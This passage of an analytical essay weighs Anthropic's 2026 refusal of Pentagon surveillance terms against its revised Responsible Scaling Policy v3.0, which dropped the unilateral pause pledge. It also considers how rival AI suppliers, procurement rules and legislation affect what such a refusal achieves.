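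General Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven when Google left it, called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018, Fortune (2026) reported. His opinion is useful because he might have been expected to side with the Pentagon and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But it concerns whether the limits were sensible, not why Anthropic wanted them.

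Much of the harshest criticism isn't about motives either. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, objected to a private veto over the military, writing that "no one elected Dario Amodei and we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine". Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* summarized Ben Thompson's view that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate but its position was intolerable. Wiblin, defending the company, answered charges that it and its supporters were hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic. Only the charge of hypocrisy depends on what Anthropic's leaders really wanted, since they could be sincere and still be wrong to set limits for an elected government.

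### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

A developer that won't sell surveillance tools may still be unwilling to delay a dangerous model, because a delay can cost it far more than the lost sales. Anthropic revised its position on such delays in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It published this version on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum and the same week Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

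Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, starting in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model gained certain abilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy implied Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The new policy drops that language. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had abandoned its pledge to pause, and the new policy's text supports this. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safeguards that would keep risk low across the industry are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

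The change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. As Williams and Freund describe the revision, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, and now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

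The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
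- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

None of these cases involves a close race against a careless competitor, which Anthropic says is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic can still choose to slow down in such a race, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to do so.

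Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

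Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they often didn't. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

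Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that another problem was pressure on the judgment of the staff assessing risks, who knew that declaring a model dangerous could stop the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of passing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon's ultimatum didn't cause it. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed itself to pausing.

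Outsiders disagreed about how much the revision damaged Anthropic's credibility. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to prefer the new version, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and considered an honest statement of its limits better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

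Anthropic's argument for the revision is hard to reconcile with its refusal two days later. If stopping alone is pointless because competitors will carry on, then refusing the Pentagon was pointless too, since OpenAI was ready to take the work. The company may consider helping with mass surveillance wrong in itself, whoever else does it, but judge the speed of development by its results. It could also argue that losing the Pentagon as a customer wouldn't stop its safety research, whereas falling behind its competitors might.

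Outsiders can infer very little from a refusal about whether Anthropic would accept a long pause, and the difference in cost may be enough to explain why. Understanding AI gave Anthropic's projected revenue for 2026 as $18 billion. If a long pause cost it a third of that (an invented share), the loss would be $6 billion, almost nine times the $675 million calculated earlier for a refusal.

The revision isn't strong evidence against Anthropic's commitment to safety either, because a company that sincerely believed in the collective action problem could have written the same text as one that had tired of the constraint. The two should behave differently afterward, since, as Williams and Freund point out, a company that thinks only coordination can work ought to push hard for regulation. Anthropic has supported regulation despite some political harm to itself, but Williams and Freund thought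 it did less than its own argument required. In October, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's stock-market filing played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a company selling shares has good reason to present itself as ordinary.

### When a rival supplies the refused service

Anthropic's refusal did not keep capable AI from the Pentagon for long. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

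Replacing Claude everywhere took about seven months. A use that Anthropic had barred could have started much sooner, because the Pentagon had cleared xAI's Grok for classified systems a few days before the refusal. Alexander had heard that officials didn't think Grok was good enough, which would have delayed that use slightly. Sanders and Schneier added that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it could use even if every large developer refused.

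Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30% chance that the Pentagon would use Claude for mass surveillance within two years if Anthropic agreed to its terms, and a 27% chance that it would use another model for this if Anthropic refused. Because rivals are willing to supply the Pentagon, refusing would lower the chance of mass surveillance by only three percentage points. A company that cared only about preventing it would give up little revenue for that reduction. A company that gives up a lot must also want something else, such as to avoid taking part itself, to influence what others do later, or to protect its reputation. The availability of other models therefore makes a refusal less useful, but it doesn't help us tell whether the motive was conscience or marketing.

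A refusal prevents more when the customer has no good alternative. Anthropic's law enforcement restrictions may have stopped some surveillance in 2025, because Claude was sometimes the only top model cleared for top-secret work. The complaint that a private company holds a veto over the government is also strongest in such cases, because the government can't easily replace the supplier.

Shapiro argued that refusing could make things worse, because the work goes to a model whose developer has "no internal culture of restraint", and the company that cared most loses its influence. The same argument would justify taking almost any contract, since a company can always imagine a worse supplier. It also assumes that a developer supplying the Pentagon can influence how officers use its model, but Anthropic couldn't see their prompts.

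A refusal can change the terms on which others sell, which is the best reply to the substitution argument. Earlier in February, OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Within days of Anthropic's refusal and the public reaction, OpenAI negotiated additional surveillance limits for its classified contract. Harbaugh noted that critics doubted these limits would bind the Pentagon any better, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have asked for them without the controversy.

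The effect seems to have faded quickly. In April, Google accepted a contract with weaker wording than OpenAI's. If the refusal had set a new minimum for the industry, Google's contract should have been at least as strict.

Voluntary safety frameworks have had a more lasting influence on law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, and by early 2026 a total of 11 companies, including those two, had followed Anthropic. Williams and Freund write that these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic says the resulting rules require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a framework costs a developer much less than pausing, so the influence of these policies on law doesn't show that more expensive restraint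 would spread the same way.

Federal procurement rules moved against usage restrictions in 2026. In January, before Anthropic's public refusal, Hegseth required contracts to allow any lawful use. The June directive against AI companies that limit government use came after the refusal, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. Other developers considering a refusal can now see that they could lose Pentagon work too.

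Legislation could settle the matter for every supplier at once. *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) called for governance that doesn't leave principled companies standing alone. Sanders and Schneier wanted new legal limits on military uses that the public finds unacceptable, because they didn't expect any company's resistance to last. Landrith and Minevich should find such a law hard to oppose, at least on surveillance, because both say that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. By their account, a statute that clearly covered data bought from brokers would take nothing away from the Pentagon.
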